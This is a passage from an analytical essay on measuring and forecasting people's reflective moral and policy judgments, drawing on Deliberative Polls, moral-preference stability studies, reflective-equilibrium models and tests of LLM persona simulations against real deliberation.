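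The Korean poll can be examined more closely because its organizers surveyed the participants several times. In 2017 President Moon Jae-in stopped work on two nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6, which were 28.8% complete and had already cost $1.4 billion. After a public outcry, he promised to respect the recommendation of a commission that would consult a panel of citizens. According to Participedia, an online catalogue of public participation projects, the commission surveyed 20,000 people, of whom 5,981 were interested in taking part. It drew 500 of them at random, balancing the panel by sex, age and opinion about the reactors. The panelists studied at home for about a month with a 70-page sourcebook and online lectures. They then met for three days in October, and 471 of them completed the process.

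The final vote was 59.5% for finishing the reactors and 40.5% for abandoning them, and Moon accepted the result. The head of the commission said that members had become more and more convinced and that many people in their twenties and thirties had changed their views (Jung, 2017, *59.5% vs 40.5% for resumption of nuclear project*).

The earlier surveys complicate this account. Jang, Min and colleagues (2026), in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, who compared AI simulations of the panel with the real one, give its support for finishing the reactors at three stages, leaving out the undecided:

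| Stage | Support for finishing the reactors |
|---|---|
| Before any information | 57.0% |
| After studying at home | 59.3% |
| After the three-day meeting | 59.2% |

Among people who took a side, then, opinion moved by about two points, which could easily be chance. The undecided fell from 35.8% of the panel to 3.3%. Across the whole panel, support for finishing the reactors rose from about 37% to 57%, and support for abandoning them rose from about 28% to 39%, so the two sides grew nearly in proportion to their original sizes. Isozaki (2018), in *Policy Shift of Energy Policy and the ‘Public Opinion’ in South Korea*, similarly notes that most of those who began undecided ended up in favor of finishing.

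A forecaster who predicted no change would have been wrong by 2 points or by 20, depending on how the testers count undecided people. On the measure that gives 20, a chatbot could look skilful just by predicting that most people would make up their minds. Testers therefore need to decide how to count the undecided before they seal the forecasts.

Other polls have recorded larger changes. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's website shows results for 38 questions from seven polls, on which opinion moved by an average of 16 points. The lab calls these "selected results", so they are probably among the more striking ones. One also looks like a misprint, because it shows the share of South Koreans calling unification with the North "unnecessary" rising from 72% to 91%, while the share calling it beneficial rose from 48% to 73%.

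### Would a second poll give the same result?

The eight Texas polls come closest to repeating one poll several times, since customers in the same state considered much the same choices within a few years. Fishkin reports that each sample ended up supporting some mixture of natural gas, renewable energy and conservation. This agreement is encouraging, but the same research team advised the companies throughout, so any bias in the team's methods could have affected all eight polls.

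The average of 84% doesn't show how far apart the eight results were. If all eight samples had come from one population and gone through identical weekends, sampling alone would have made their results vary with a standard deviation of about 2.6 points. A wider spread would reflect real differences between the customers, the briefings or the moderators. The wider the spread, the less precisely a forecaster can predict the next poll.

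Polls on similar subjects in different countries are harder to compare. Matsui (2020) contrasts the Korean poll with one that the Japanese government held in 2012 on its nuclear goals for 2030. Support for abolishing nuclear power increased significantly in Japan, while in Korea support increased for finishing two half-built reactors. These results conflict less than they seem to, because the Japanese participants were deliberating a year after the Fukushima disaster and were not deciding what to do with half-built reactors. Support for an eventual phase-out also increased in Korea.

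Deliberative Polls vary somewhat in procedure. The Korean organizers used groups of nine or ten, smaller than Fishkin recommends, and began every session with presentations from both sides, which his procedure leaves out. Each session included an hour of group discussion, so over four sessions a participant had about 25 minutes to speak, minus the time the group spent agreeing on its questions. Many participants complained that this was too short. Anyone asking a chatbot to forecast "the result of a Deliberative Poll" would need to specify such details.

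Organizers could most easily steer the result through the briefing. In Korea, each side wrote its own chapter of the sourcebook, and the commission had experts check only the numbers. The Korean Nuclear Society (2017), which sided with the reactors' supporters, protested that the supporters had objected to 19 points in the opponents' material. By its count, the opponents had corrected two, added a footnote to five, and left 12 false claims in place. Because the Society was partisan and its side won, the protest is weak evidence that the sourcebook changed the outcome, but it does show that the two sides had not agreed on what a balanced briefing would contain.

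The commission reversed the order of the two sides' chapters in a random half of the sourcebooks, a precaution that testers could copy. Comparing the two halves of the panel would show whether reading order affects people's conclusions, which is a simple test of path dependence. To test whether the content matters, organizers would have to give each random half of the sample a briefing written by a different team. If both briefings met the standard of balance and their readers still reached different conclusions, the standard would be too loose to define a single forecasting target.

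Every large Deliberative Poll also repeats the deliberation in many small groups. A panel of 471 people, divided into groups of nine or ten, has about 50 groups. If organizers assign people to groups at random, the results should differ between groups only by chance, unless the mix of people or the moderator affects them.

None of these checks would reveal a problem with who attends. Only 30% of the Koreans surveyed were interested in taking part. The commission matched the panel to the larger survey on initial opinions about the reactors, but people who will give up a month of evenings may respond to arguments differently from people who won't. The control group can't show whether they do, because its members don't deliberate.

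### Reading, discussion and social pressure

Even if two polls gave the same result, participants might have changed their minds for poor reasons, such as wanting to agree with a confident person in their group. Researchers could investigate this by finding out when participants changed their minds.

In *When Does Deliberation Begin?* (2003), Robert Goodin and Simon Niemeyer studied a citizens' jury of 12 people in Queensland, Australia, considering what to do about a controversial road through a rainforest. They measured the jurors' attitudes at the start, after the jurors had visited the site and heard from experts, and again after they had discussed the issue among themselves. Most of the change happened before the formal discussion began, and Goodin and Niemeyer concluded that much of deliberation takes place inside people's heads.

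Twelve jurors are too few to support firm conclusions, and they had listened and traveled together, so even the first phase wasn't solitary. The Korean figures partly fit the same pattern. The small shift between the two sides happened during home study, and the three-day meeting did not change the balance. But the meeting did help people decide. About 170 of the 471 participants were undecided at the outset. According to Kim, Lee and Ngumo (2019), in *Analysis of the results of Participatory Surveys for Public Deliberation*, about 130 were still undecided before the meeting, and only about 13 afterwards.

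If reading accounts for most of the effect of a Deliberative Poll, one person with a good briefing could get much of the benefit at a fraction of the cost. But comparing reading with discussion may understate the effect of discussion, because people who expect to argue with strangers may read the briefing more carefully.

The best-known worry about the discussion itself is group polarization. Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar, argued in *The Law of Group Polarization* (2002) that members of a deliberating group typically move further in the direction they already leaned. If most of a group favors locking the doors, most of the arguments anyone hears will be for locking them. Members who want the others' approval also have a reason to sound a little firmer than they feel. In an experiment in Colorado, Sunstein and two colleagues had people from liberal Boulder talk with each other and people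 from conservative Colorado Springs do the same. The two sets of groups moved further apart, and opinions within each group became more alike.

Deliberative Polls are meant to keep group discussion from distorting people's views by mixing participants at random, supplying arguments for both sides and using trained moderators. In *Deliberative Distortions?* (2022), Robert Luskin, Gaurav Sood, Fishkin and Kyu Hahn tested whether these measures work. They looked for three distortions in 2,601 combinations of a small group and an issue, taken from 21 Deliberative Polls: groups becoming more uniform, moving towards the nearer extreme, and moving towards the views of their socially advantaged members. They found little of any of the three. The dataset is large, but three of the four researchers had helped to develop or run such polls, so an independent analysis would be welcome.

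The Stanford lab's published results allow a crude check of whether polarization is the main cause of the changes in opinion. Opinion moved against the side that started ahead on 25 of 37 questions, leaving out the apparent misprint and counting everyone who didn't agree with a statement as the other side. For example, support in Britain for a referendum on leaving the European Union fell from 60% to 45%, and support for South Korean nuclear weapons fell from 53% to 34%. If polarization were the main cause, most of the changes should have favored the side that started ahead.

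However, deliberation doesn't always bring political camps together. *How deliberation changes public opinions on nuclear energy* (2020) found that learning deepened political divides in the Korean poll, while the gap between the parties narrowed in the American data. A wider gap doesn't necessarily mean the deliberation was bad, since two people who want different things may disagree more once they both understand what a policy would do.

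### The Deliberative Reason Index

Researchers can also test whether people's conclusions fit the considerations they say matter to them. The Deliberative Reason Index, developed by Simon Niemeyer, Francesco Veri and colleagues, does this without assuming that any conclusion is right. As *The Deliberative Deficit* (Flechtner, 2026) explains, participants rate 20 to 40 statements about the issue, called considerations, and rank a few policies. For each pair of participants, the researchers calculate how similar their ratings are and how similar their rankings are. The more two people agree about what matters, the more they should agree about what to do.

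The formula is

*DRI = 1 − (2/m) × Σ |ρ(Cᵢ, Cⱼ) − ρ(Pᵢ, Pⱼ)|*

Here *Cᵢ* is person *i*'s list of ratings, *Pᵢ* is their ranking of the policies, and the sum runs over the *m* pairs. Spearman's rank correlation, *ρ*, is 1 if two people put things in the same order and −1 if they put them in opposite orders.

Suppose Ana, Ben and Carl discuss locked doors in care homes. To keep the arithmetic short, they rank only four considerations and four policies:

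| | Considerations, most important first | Policies before discussion, best first |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | safety, family's wishes, cost, freedom | lock all, lock if family agrees, alarms, leave open |
| Ben | safety, family's wishes, freedom, cost | alarms, leave open, lock all, lock if family agrees |
| Carl | freedom, cost, family's wishes, safety | leave open, alarms, lock if family agrees, lock all |

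Ana and Ben care about nearly the same things but want nearly opposite policies. During the discussion, Ben learns that alarms usually bring staff too late. He now ranks "lock if family agrees" first, followed by "lock all", "leave open" and "alarms". Nobody else changes anything.

| Pair | Considerations | Policies before | Gap before | Policies after | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana and Ben | 0.8 | −0.6 | 1.4 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
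| Ana and Carl | −1.0 | −1.0 | 0 | −1.0 | 0 |
| Ben and Carl | −0.8 | 0.6 | 1.4 | −0.6 | 0.2 |

The index rises from 1 − (2/3) × 2.8 = −0.87 to 1 − (2/3) × 0.4 = 0.73. Ana and Carl still disagree about everything, but that doesn't lower the score because they also disagree about what matters. Flechtner gives the index's range as −1 to 1, but the formula allows lower scores. Two people who ranked the considerations identically and the policies in opposite orders would score −3.

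According to Flechtner, researchers have validated the index on 19 deliberations about subjects including climate policy and bioethics, and it reliably rises when deliberation succeeds. It suits the forecasting target because realists and anti-realists can calculate it the same way. When opinion moves during a poll, the poll gives better evidence of reasoning if the index rises than if it falls.

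A high score can still come from poor reasoning. If a one-sided briefing persuaded all three people to adopt the same considerations and the same policies, every gap would be zero and the index would be 1. The index would also be 1 if all three ranked freedom first and agreed that the best policy was to lock every door. This is because the index compares people with each other and doesn't measure whether a person's considerations support the policies they favor.

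### From policy to morality

Most questions in Deliberative Polls are about policy, and people can change their minds about a policy without changing their values. Aju Daily reported that 53.2% of the Korean panel wanted the country to reduce its use of nuclear power, 35.5% wanted to keep it at the same level, and 9.7% wanted more. The members also rated safety as their most important concern, at 6.7 out of 7. Yet most of them voted to finish the reactors. Isozaki attributes this to their belief that the country couldn't switch to renewable energy immediately. If so, a cheap way to store solar power might have reversed the vote without changing anyone's values. A chatbot could have forecast the vote by knowing what people would learn about electricity supply, without being good at predicting moral judgments.

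A 2007 poll in Sofia, Bulgaria, on policies towards the Roma minority came closer to a moral question:

| Statement | Agreed before | Agreed after |
|---|---|---|
| The Roma should live in separate neighborhoods | 43% | 21% |
| Roma neighborhoods breed crime and disease that affect everyone | 60% | 69% |
| Roma schools should close, with buses taking the children to other schools | 42% | 66% |

Support for segregation halved even though more participants came to think poorly of the segregated neighborhoods, so a better opinion of those places doesn't explain the change. Some participants may have concluded that segregation caused the crime and disease, which is a factual belief. Others may have come to think it unjust to confine people there. We can't tell these explanations apart from the totals, because they don't show who changed their mind about what.

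Organizers could ask about facts and values separately. In a poll on Owen's dilemma, they might ask how much a care home reduces the risk of a serious fall. They could then ask whether a son may break his promise if moving his mother would halve that risk, and whether he may break it if moving her would not change the risk. A change in a participant's risk estimate would show that she had learned about care homes, while a change in her moral answers would show that she had revised her view of promises. A chatbot would have to forecast all three answers.

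Deliberation may also work differently on questions closely tied to people's identities. Hewitt and colleagues note that the evidence for Deliberative Polls reducing polarization comes from complex policy matters rather than symbolic issues strongly tied to identity. Many moral disputes are partly symbolic in this way, so past polls on taxes and energy may be a poor guide to how people would change their minds about abortion.

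Ireland put abortion to a deliberating sample of citizens, although not in a Deliberative Poll. At the time, the Irish constitution recognized an equal right to life for a pregnant woman and the fetus. Between November 2016 and April 2017, a Citizens' Assembly of 99 randomly selected people, chaired by a judge, spent five weekends on the subject. They heard from doctors, lawyers, ethicists and campaigners on both sides, discussed the question at small tables, and voted by secret ballot. In the ballots, 87% opposed keeping the provision in full, and 64% recommended allowing abortion for any reason. In a referendum in May 2018, 66.4% of voters chose to repeal the provision.

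The 64% and 66.4% figures come from votes on different questions, though people often cite their closeness as a sign that the assembly anticipated the public's judgment. The assembly's ballot on the provision itself was closer to the referendum question, and its result differed from the referendum's by about 20 points. Some of that gap may be the effect of five weekends of deliberation, which the voters hadn't had, and some may come from differences between the members and the electorate. The assembly had no control group and no opening survey to compare with the final ballots, so testers couldn't say how much better a forecast of 64% was than predicting that nobody would change their mind.

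## Structured reflection by individuals

A Deliberative Poll might show that, after deliberating, 60% of people in Owen's city think a son in his position should move his mother into care. Owen could still be one of the 40% who think he shouldn't. He knows what his mother was afraid of when she asked for the promise, and he would have to live with breaking it. If good advice to Owen is advice he would stand by, testers have to find out what Owen himself thinks after reflection.

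In structured reflection, an individual goes through a reflection procedure without a representative assembly. Owen's two weeks of reading and visits would be an example. Researchers have tried several other procedures, most of which take minutes. They didn't design these procedures to test a chatbot's forecasts.

### Asking the same question again

The simplest procedure is to ask someone the same question repeatedly and see whether the answer settles. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) did this in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asking participants which of two fictional patients should get the only available kidney. Participants compared 60 pairs in each of ten sessions over two weeks. In the larger of the two studies, the patients differed in the years of life they would gain, their elderly dependents, their time on the waiting list, the hours they could work afterwards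 and their weight. Six pairs appeared in every session, with the details rearranged to make them harder to recognize.

Boerstler and colleagues measured instability as the share of times a participant departed from their own usual answer. If a participant saw a pair ten times and chose patient A eight times, her instability was 20%. Instability can't exceed 50%, because the usual answer is whichever one the participant gives more often. It was 1% or less on the easy pairs. On the four pairs that divided participants, it averaged between 10% and 14%, although the paper's abstract gives a range of 10–18%.

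For the noise ceiling, testers need a different figure, the chance that two answers differ. Two answers picked at random from that participant's ten would differ about 36% of the time. If average instability is 14%, two answers differ 24% of the time when everyone is equally unsteady, but only 14% of the time when 28% of people answer at random and the rest always give the same answer. The lowest Brier score that a forecaster could expect on such a question is therefore between 0.07 and 0.12.

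The measure also makes people look steadier than they are. In the larger study, someone who attended every session saw each repeated pair 20 times. If she chose by tossing a coin each time, her more common answer would make up about 59% of her choices on average, so her recorded instability would be 41% instead of 50%.

The two studies were small, with 19 and 52 people in the analysis. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) followed them with a similar study of 404 people who completed three to five sessions. Average instability ranged from 6% to 20% and was higher for pairs with more considerations on each side, so the original finding holds up in a much larger sample. But two-thirds of the participants who passed the attention checks dropped out before a third session, and their answers may have been less stable than those of the people who stayed.

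Carelessness doesn't seem to be the main cause of these changes. On one hard pair, Boerstler's participants spent an average of 13.7 seconds on answers that departed from their usual one and 9.1 seconds on the others. They also changed their answers more often when their other choices suggested that they gave the two patients nearly equal priority. Still, the median answer to a repeated pair took six seconds, and participants received no new information between sessions, so repeated questioning mainly measures how much answers vary without further reflection. Testers need this baseline to judge whether reflection has an effect. If a fifth of people change their answers after visiting care homes, but a fifth would have changed them anyway, the visits may not have changed anyone's mind.

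Keswani and colleagues looked for signs that some changes were more than noise. They fitted a statistical model to each person's choices in each session and found that about half of the participants tended to rely on fewer features as the sessions went on. These people may have been getting tired or working out what mattered to them. Researchers can't tell which from the choices alone, so Keswani and colleagues recommend also asking people for their reasons.

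People with less stable answers were also harder to predict. Neural networks trained on each person's own answers had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the least stable group than for the most stable one. A single model trained on everyone's answers did worse than these personal models for every group. That is some reason to predict a person's views from their own answers rather than from other people's, but the pooled model was also a different type of model, a fine-tuned GPT-2, which may have affected the result.

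### Choosing from behind a veil

Owen would have his evenings free if his mother moved, and he may be unable to tell how much this affects his judgment. John Rawls proposed that people choose principles for their society from behind a veil of ignorance, without knowing what position they will occupy in it. Owen could similarly choose a rule for promises like his as if he didn't know whether he would be the son, the mother or the sister.

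Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023), in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*, tried this in five studies with 2,508 people. Each participant played a game in which four players harvested trees from fields of different quality, with help from an AI assistant. The other three players were really bots. The participant decided whether the assistant should help the worst-placed players or collect as many trees as possible, which meant helping the best-placed ones. Some participants chose behind a veil of ignorance, before they learned which field they had, and others chose afterwards. In four of the five studies, those behind the veil were more likely to have the assistant help the worst-placed players.

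After the game, participants learned what field they would have in another, hypothetical round and chose a principle again. Weidinger and colleagues were most interested in people whose original principle had helped them but would now leave them without help. In the second study, these proportions kept it:

| Original principle | Chose behind the veil | Chose knowing their field |
|---|---|---|
| Help the worst-placed | 66% | 30% |
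| Collect as many trees as possible | 29% | 33% |

Weidinger and colleagues call this "reflective endorsement" and conclude that choices made behind the veil are more likely to last. But the gap between 66% and 30% may partly reflect who was in each group. Many people who knew they had a poor field presumably chose to help the worst-placed players because they would benefit, and lost that reason when they moved to a better field. People behind the veil couldn't choose for that reason, so the veil could produce the gap without making anyone's judgment firmer.

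The second choice also came within minutes of the first, with no money at stake and no new arguments. It tested whether a person's judgment holds when their interests change, which is only one part of reflection. The result didn't appear in the last two studies, in which participants either knew that the other players were bots or saw the principles labelled only "A" and "B". Those studies had about 250 people each, so they could have been too small to detect a moderate effect.

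Testers could use the second choice to check Owen's answer by asking whether he would still say yes if his sister were the one losing sleep and he only visited on Sundays. Using the whole veil is more contentious, because it makes impartiality a condition of good judgment. Owen's sister might object that a son owes his mother something that an impartial chooser would overlook.

### Putting values into words

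When researchers ask people about their values, people often answer with slogans. In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) had GPT-4 interview people about what they pay attention to when they make a choice that matters to them. The chatbot might ask for a story from the person's own life, or about someone they admire. It then listed what the person paid attention to on a short "values card", which the person could edit.

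Owen might begin with "a promise is a promise". After he answers some questions, his card might record that he attends to what exactly he promised and whether his mother could still release him from it. Someone else's card might record that she attends to what the person asking for the promise was afraid of.

Klingefjord and colleagues then asked which values were wiser. By their definition, a person considers one value wiser than another in a given context if, once she has learned to choose by the first, she no longer needs the second. The wiser value may clarify what was important about the other, or balance it with something else that matters. For example, someone who learns to ask what a promise was meant to protect might feel she no longer needs to check its exact wording.

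Participants read stories about fictional people who moved from one value to another, and said whether each person had become wiser. If most of them agreed, the researchers drew an arrow from the old value to the new one, building a network called a moral graph. In a trial, 500 Americans each chose one of three questions, such as how to advise a Christian girl considering an abortion. The resulting graph had 85 values and 100 arrows, with only one small cycle, in which following the arrows led back to the starting value. When participants saw where their own value was in the graph, 89% thought its position was fair.

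An arrow in the graph can be read as a forecast that people who hold the old value would come to prefer the new one if they thought about it. But the trial didn't test such forecasts, since participants judged fictional people and the median participant finished in 15 minutes. To test them, researchers would have to return to people who held the old value and see whether they had adopted the new one.

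Another weakness is that GPT-4 wrote the stories, with instructions to make each change look like a plausible gain in wisdom. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that a convincing story might sway participants. Researchers could check this by giving half of the participants a story in which the same person changes in the opposite direction. If most readers of each version thought the person had become wiser, their answers would reflect the storytelling.

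### Working towards reflective equilibrium

Owen could instead adjust his principles and his judgments about cases until they fit together, as Rawls described. Claus Beisbart, Gregor Betz and Georg Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, turned this process into a formal model that a computer can run. A person starts with initial commitments *C*₀. She then adjusts her current commitments *C* and a theory *T*, which is a set of principles, to get a high score on

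*Z = a × Account(C, T) + s × Systematicity(T) + f × Faithfulness(C, C₀)*

Account is high if the theory implies the current commitments and little that conflicts with them. Systematicity is high if a few principles imply a lot. Faithfulness is high if most of the initial commitments remain. The weights *a*, *s* and *f* add up to 1.

The model first holds the commitments fixed and searches for the theory with the best combination of account and systematicity. It then holds that theory fixed and searches for the commitments with the best combination of account and faithfulness. It repeats these steps until neither the theory nor the commitments change.

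Suppose Owen begins with two commitments. He thinks that a woman who promised her husband he would die at home may call an ambulance when he is choking, and that he himself must not move his mother. For simplicity, suppose he considers only two principles, "promises bind whatever happens" and "promises give way to serious danger". Each principle fits one commitment and contradicts the other, so their scores are tied and the model picks one at random.

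If the model picks "promises give way to serious danger", his commitment to keeping his mother at home no longer fits. He can keep the commitment and lose some account, or reverse it and lose some faithfulness. The model counts these losses as equal before weighting them, so if *a* is 0.35 and *f* is 0.10, he reverses the commitment and concludes he may move her. If the model picks the other principle, he concludes that he must keep her at home and that the woman should not have called the ambulance. In both cases, his principles and judgments end up fitting together perfectly.

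The second conclusion looks absurd, because Owen is surely more certain about the ambulance than about his mother. But in the basic model, a person either has a commitment or doesn't, so this difference has no effect. Allowing for degrees of certainty would break the tie here, but other ties could remain.

In *Does Reflective Equilibrium Help Us Converge?* (2023), Andreas Freivogel used simulations of the model to study whether different starting points lead to the same result. They didn't always, but the process did increase agreement. He concluded that reflective equilibrium can justify more than one view, but not just any view. The simulations used artificial sets of sentences and reasoners who never tire or forget, so they can't be used to estimate how often real people would diverge. They do show that people can reach different conclusions without anyone making a mistake in reasoning.

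### Order effects among philosophers

Chance determined which principle Owen considered. The order in which real people meet two cases can have a similar effect. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers’ biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, tested 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Participants judged two ways of saving five people from a runaway boxcar. One was to divert it onto a track where it would kill one person. For about half of the participants, the other was to push a hiker into its path.

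On a scale where 7 was extremely bad, people rated the diversion 3.2 on average when they judged it first and 4.2 when they judged it second. Among those who saw the hiker case, 24% rated the two acts equally when the diversion came first, and 45% did so when it came second. The order therefore determined the answer for at least about 21% of them. The true share could be much higher, because people affected in opposite ways would cancel out in the totals.

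Schwitzgebel and Cushman asked half of the participants to reflect before each answer by considering arguments on both sides and how they would respond to other versions of the case. These participants had to wait at least 15 seconds before answering, and they took a median of 98 seconds on the first case, compared with 49 for the others. The order effect was no smaller in this group, but reflection did affect people's answers. Of those asked to reflect, 39% rated their two cases the same, compared with 54% of the others.

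Philosophers were about as susceptible to the order of the cases as other academics. Among the 99 philosophy professors who specialized in ethics and gave usable answers, the share who rated the two cases the same was 26% in one order and 56% in the other. Philosophers who said they already had a stable opinion on these cases were no less affected. A minute and a half of thought is a weak test of reflection, but many of these people had thought about such cases for years, so giving Owen longer may not remove the effect.

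The evidence about principles is more encouraging. In 2012, Schwitzgebel and Cushman found that the order in which philosophers saw cases also affected whether they then endorsed a general principle about them, with 62% endorsing it after one order and 46% after the other. In the new study, the figures were 59% and 62%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. So it might be easier to predict which principles Owen will endorse than what he will say about his mother.

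### When reflection could go either way

When reflection is path dependent, there is no single answer to predict, only a probability averaged over the possible paths:

*Pr[J(i, q, R) = yes] = Σ Pr(path) × Pr[J(i, q, R) = yes, given that path]*

Suppose Owen has a 0.9 chance of saying yes if he visits the care homes first, and a 0.5 chance if he first meets the family who look after a parent at home. If a coin toss decides the order, the best forecast is 0.7, with an expected Brier score of 0.21. Testers could lower the best expected score by fixing the order in advance. It would be 0.09 if the care homes came first and 0.25 if the family did, or 0.17 on average, but Owen's view would be no more settled.

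Testers should instead keep the coin toss and ask the chatbot for one forecast per order before they toss the coin. The gap between its two forecasts, 0.9 and 0.5, is a prediction of how much the order matters. Testers can check this prediction by randomly assigning many people to each order.

A forecast of 50% is ambiguous in another way. Suppose half of the people in each of three towns say yes:

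| Town | Each person's chance of saying yes | People who give different answers on two occasions | Variance between people | Variance within people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ashby | 1 for half of them, 0 for the rest | 0% | 0.25 | 0 |
| Barton | 0.9 for half of them, 0.1 for the rest | 18% | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| Corley | 0.5 for everyone | 50% | 0 | 0.25 |

Surveying everyone twice distinguishes the towns, which a single survey can't do. As with the noise ceiling, the variance within people is half the share who give different answers the second time. Subtracting it from the total variance, which is 0.25 in all three towns, gives the variance between people.

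Boerstler's participants were most like the people of Barton. On the most evenly divided pair, they chose patient A 53% of the time overall, but the average person gave their own usual answer 86% of the time. Changes in individuals' own answers made up roughly 27% to 47% of the total variation, depending on how the inconsistency was spread across participants. Most of the disagreement was therefore between people who each had a fairly settled view.

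Boerstler and colleagues also trained models on people's choices. People appear much less settled in these models, partly because each session supplied only about 60 answers to learn from. Models of the same person from different sessions agreed on about 80% of all possible pairs, only slightly more than the 73–75% for models of different people. Even for simulated participants who followed fixed rules perfectly, the models agreed only about 88% of the time, so the 80% figure exaggerates how much people change.

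If Owen lived in Ashby, a chatbot that gave him a 50% forecast should say that it can't tell what he would conclude. It could probably make a better forecast by asking him more questions. In Corley, no question would help, and the chatbot should say "your reflection could go either way". That claim needs evidence that people like Owen remain evenly split however much is known about them, and that many of them change their answers when they see the reasons in a different order or answer again later. The evidence can never be conclusive, because a question nobody thought to ask might have separated those who say yes from those who say no.

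Owen can still learn from such a forecast that another two weeks of the same kind of reflection probably won't settle the matter, so he might prefer a choice he can reverse, such as a month's trial stay. The chatbot could also tell him that people who visit the care homes first are more likely to say yes, and suggest that he return to the family before he decides.

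## How well AI systems predict considered judgments

Suppose Owen's city is planning a Deliberative Poll on whether care homes may lock bedroom doors at night. A chatbot could do three different things in connection with the poll, and being good at one of them doesn't imply being good at the others:

- **Direct forecast.** The chatbot states what people will judge after reflection, for example that 58% will say yes.
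- **Simulation.** The chatbot plays the participants. A tester tells it to answer as a 71-year-old widow who rents a flat, then as a 30-year-old nurse, and so on. The tester gives each character the briefing and counts their final answers.
- **Influence.** The chatbot talks to real residents, who may then change their minds in much the same way as they would have at the poll.

The forecasting target requires a direct forecast. A simulation can provide one if the tester treats the count as a prediction, but conversations with residents do not, even if they do a lot of good.

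### Predicting slow judgments from quick ones

Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues (2018), in *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning*, made an early attempt to predict slow judgments, which people reach by reasoning, research or discussion. Slow judgments are expensive to collect, so the researchers tried to predict them mainly from quick judgments, which take about 30 seconds or less.

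More than 800 people gave about 25,000 judgments in the study. Some questions were estimation puzzles, such as whether a blue whale weighs less than 50,000 kilograms, and others asked whether a politician's statement was true. For each puzzle, participants gave a probability within 15 seconds, could revise it during the next minute, and then had three more minutes to give a final answer. For the political statements, they had up to eight minutes in total and could search the web.

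The algorithms had to predict each person's final probability and were scored by average squared error, so lower scores were better. Always predicting 50% scored 0.138 on the puzzles and 0.137 on the political statements. The best algorithm scored 0.098 and 0.123, which is 29% and 10% better. It relied on other people's answers to the same question and did not use the question's wording or the person's identity, so it would have been useless for a question that nobody had answered yet. Evans and colleagues didn't compare the algorithms with a forecast that nobody would change their first answer, so we don't know whether the algorithms would have beaten it.

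Knowing the correct answer to a question is a poor way to predict what people will conclude about it. An imaginary predictor that knew every correct answer, and predicted that everyone would end up certain of it, scored 0.216 and 0.242. This was much worse than always predicting 50%, because people were often unsure or wrong even after thinking.

Evans and colleagues decided that their dataset was unsuitable for its purpose, for three reasons. The extra minutes changed participants' answers less than the researchers had hoped. Half of the participants answered about five or fewer questions of each kind, so it was hard to tell real differences between people from noise. The dataset also had fewer than 2,500 questions of each kind, too few for the algorithms to learn from the wording which questions people would find difficult.

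Modern language models have learned from far more text, so the last problem is probably less serious now. The other two would still affect anyone forecasting Owen's judgments. He would have to reflect long enough to change his mind sometimes, and answer many questions.

The method does not require questions with a correct answer. Evans and colleagues began a third task, in which researchers judged how useful a paper was for their own work, but too few volunteers took part.

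### Letting models deliberate on our behalf

Leike (2023), an alignment researcher then at OpenAI, proposed a more ambitious project on his blog, *Musings on the Alignment Problem*. Researchers would recruit people with varied backgrounds and ask each to write a page or two about the experiences that shaped their views. They would then record these people deliberating on questions of value, such as how a chatbot should respond when someone asks about abortion, and train a language model to imitate each participant, given what that person had written. The model could then simulate a group deliberating on a question that no real group had discussed.

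Simulating the group is meant to save money. Leike estimated that a reasonably representative group costs hundreds of thousands of dollars to run, and AI systems face millions of questions of value. He imagined a button beside every ChatGPT reply that would start a simulated deliberation about whether the reply was appropriate. He wanted people to keep making the important decisions themselves and to use the simulation as a cheaper approximation for the rest.

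Leike presented the proposal as a step towards coherent extrapolated volition, but it extrapolates much less. The simulated citizens are supposed to have the values people hold now. If those values change, researchers have to record new deliberations.

He suggested several ways to measure success, such as asking participants to rate how well the model represented them or comparing the simulated group's decisions with those of a real group. He considered this comparison the closest to what matters but also the most expensive. With that measure, his proposal becomes a version of the forecasting target that uses simulation to make the forecasts. He also listed the proposal's weaknesses: language models repeat stereotypes, nobody is clearly responsible for a simulated decision, and it is technically hard to make a simulated person learn about a subject and change their mind as a real one would.

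Some critics would object even to a perfect simulation. In *Can LLMs Advance Democratic Values?*, Seth Lazar and Lorenzo Manuali argue that parts of the democratic process are valuable in themselves and that automating them would destroy this value. They also argue that people who disagree deeply need fair and transparent procedures. They would therefore keep language models well away from formal democratic decisions, though they think the models could help inform public debate.

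If the council replaced its poll with a simulation, a resident on the losing side could rightly complain that she never had a chance to persuade anyone. Her complaint would be weaker if the council used the simulation only to choose which questions to put to a real poll. The objection doesn't apply to testers who use real polls to score a chatbot's forecasts, because the participants still deliberate for themselves.

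### Do simulated people change their minds as real people do?

Two studies from 2026 compared simulations with real Deliberative Polls. *Before You Poll with LLMs* (Wali and Tayyab, 2026) used America in One Room, the weekend when American voters discussed national policy. It created 526 personas, which are characters for a language model to play, each with a participant's party, age, race, income and nine other attributes. Each persona answered the survey questions once without briefing material and once with it in the prompt.

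Five of the questions were about supporters of the other party, such as whether they were thinking clearly. The table shows the average change in hostility on a 0-to-10 scale, where a negative number means people became less hostile. The last column shows the difference from the real participants' change.

| | Average change | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Real participants | −0.21 | |
| No-change forecast | 0 | 0.21 |
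| DeepSeek V3 | +0.02 | 0.23 |
| GPT-5.1 | +0.50 | 0.71 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −1.04 | 0.83 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −1.36 | 1.15 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −1.42 | 1.21 |

None of the models beat the forecast that nobody would change their mind. DeepSeek came close only because its personas hardly changed their answers. Claude, Gemini and Llama got the direction right but exaggerated the change by a factor of five to seven. GPT-5.1's Democratic, Republican and independent personas all became more hostile, while real members of all three groups became less hostile. GPT-5.1 did better on policy, where it got the direction wrong on 12 of 47 questions, though getting the direction right is a low standard.

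Wali and Tayyab ran Claude, Llama and DeepSeek on only 100 personas each, so those figures are less certain. The comparison is also somewhat unfair to all five models, because the real participants spent a weekend talking to people from the other party and questioning experts, while the personas only read a briefing. Meeting the other side may be what reduces hostility. Without a group of people who only read the briefing, we can't tell how much of the gap comes from this difference.

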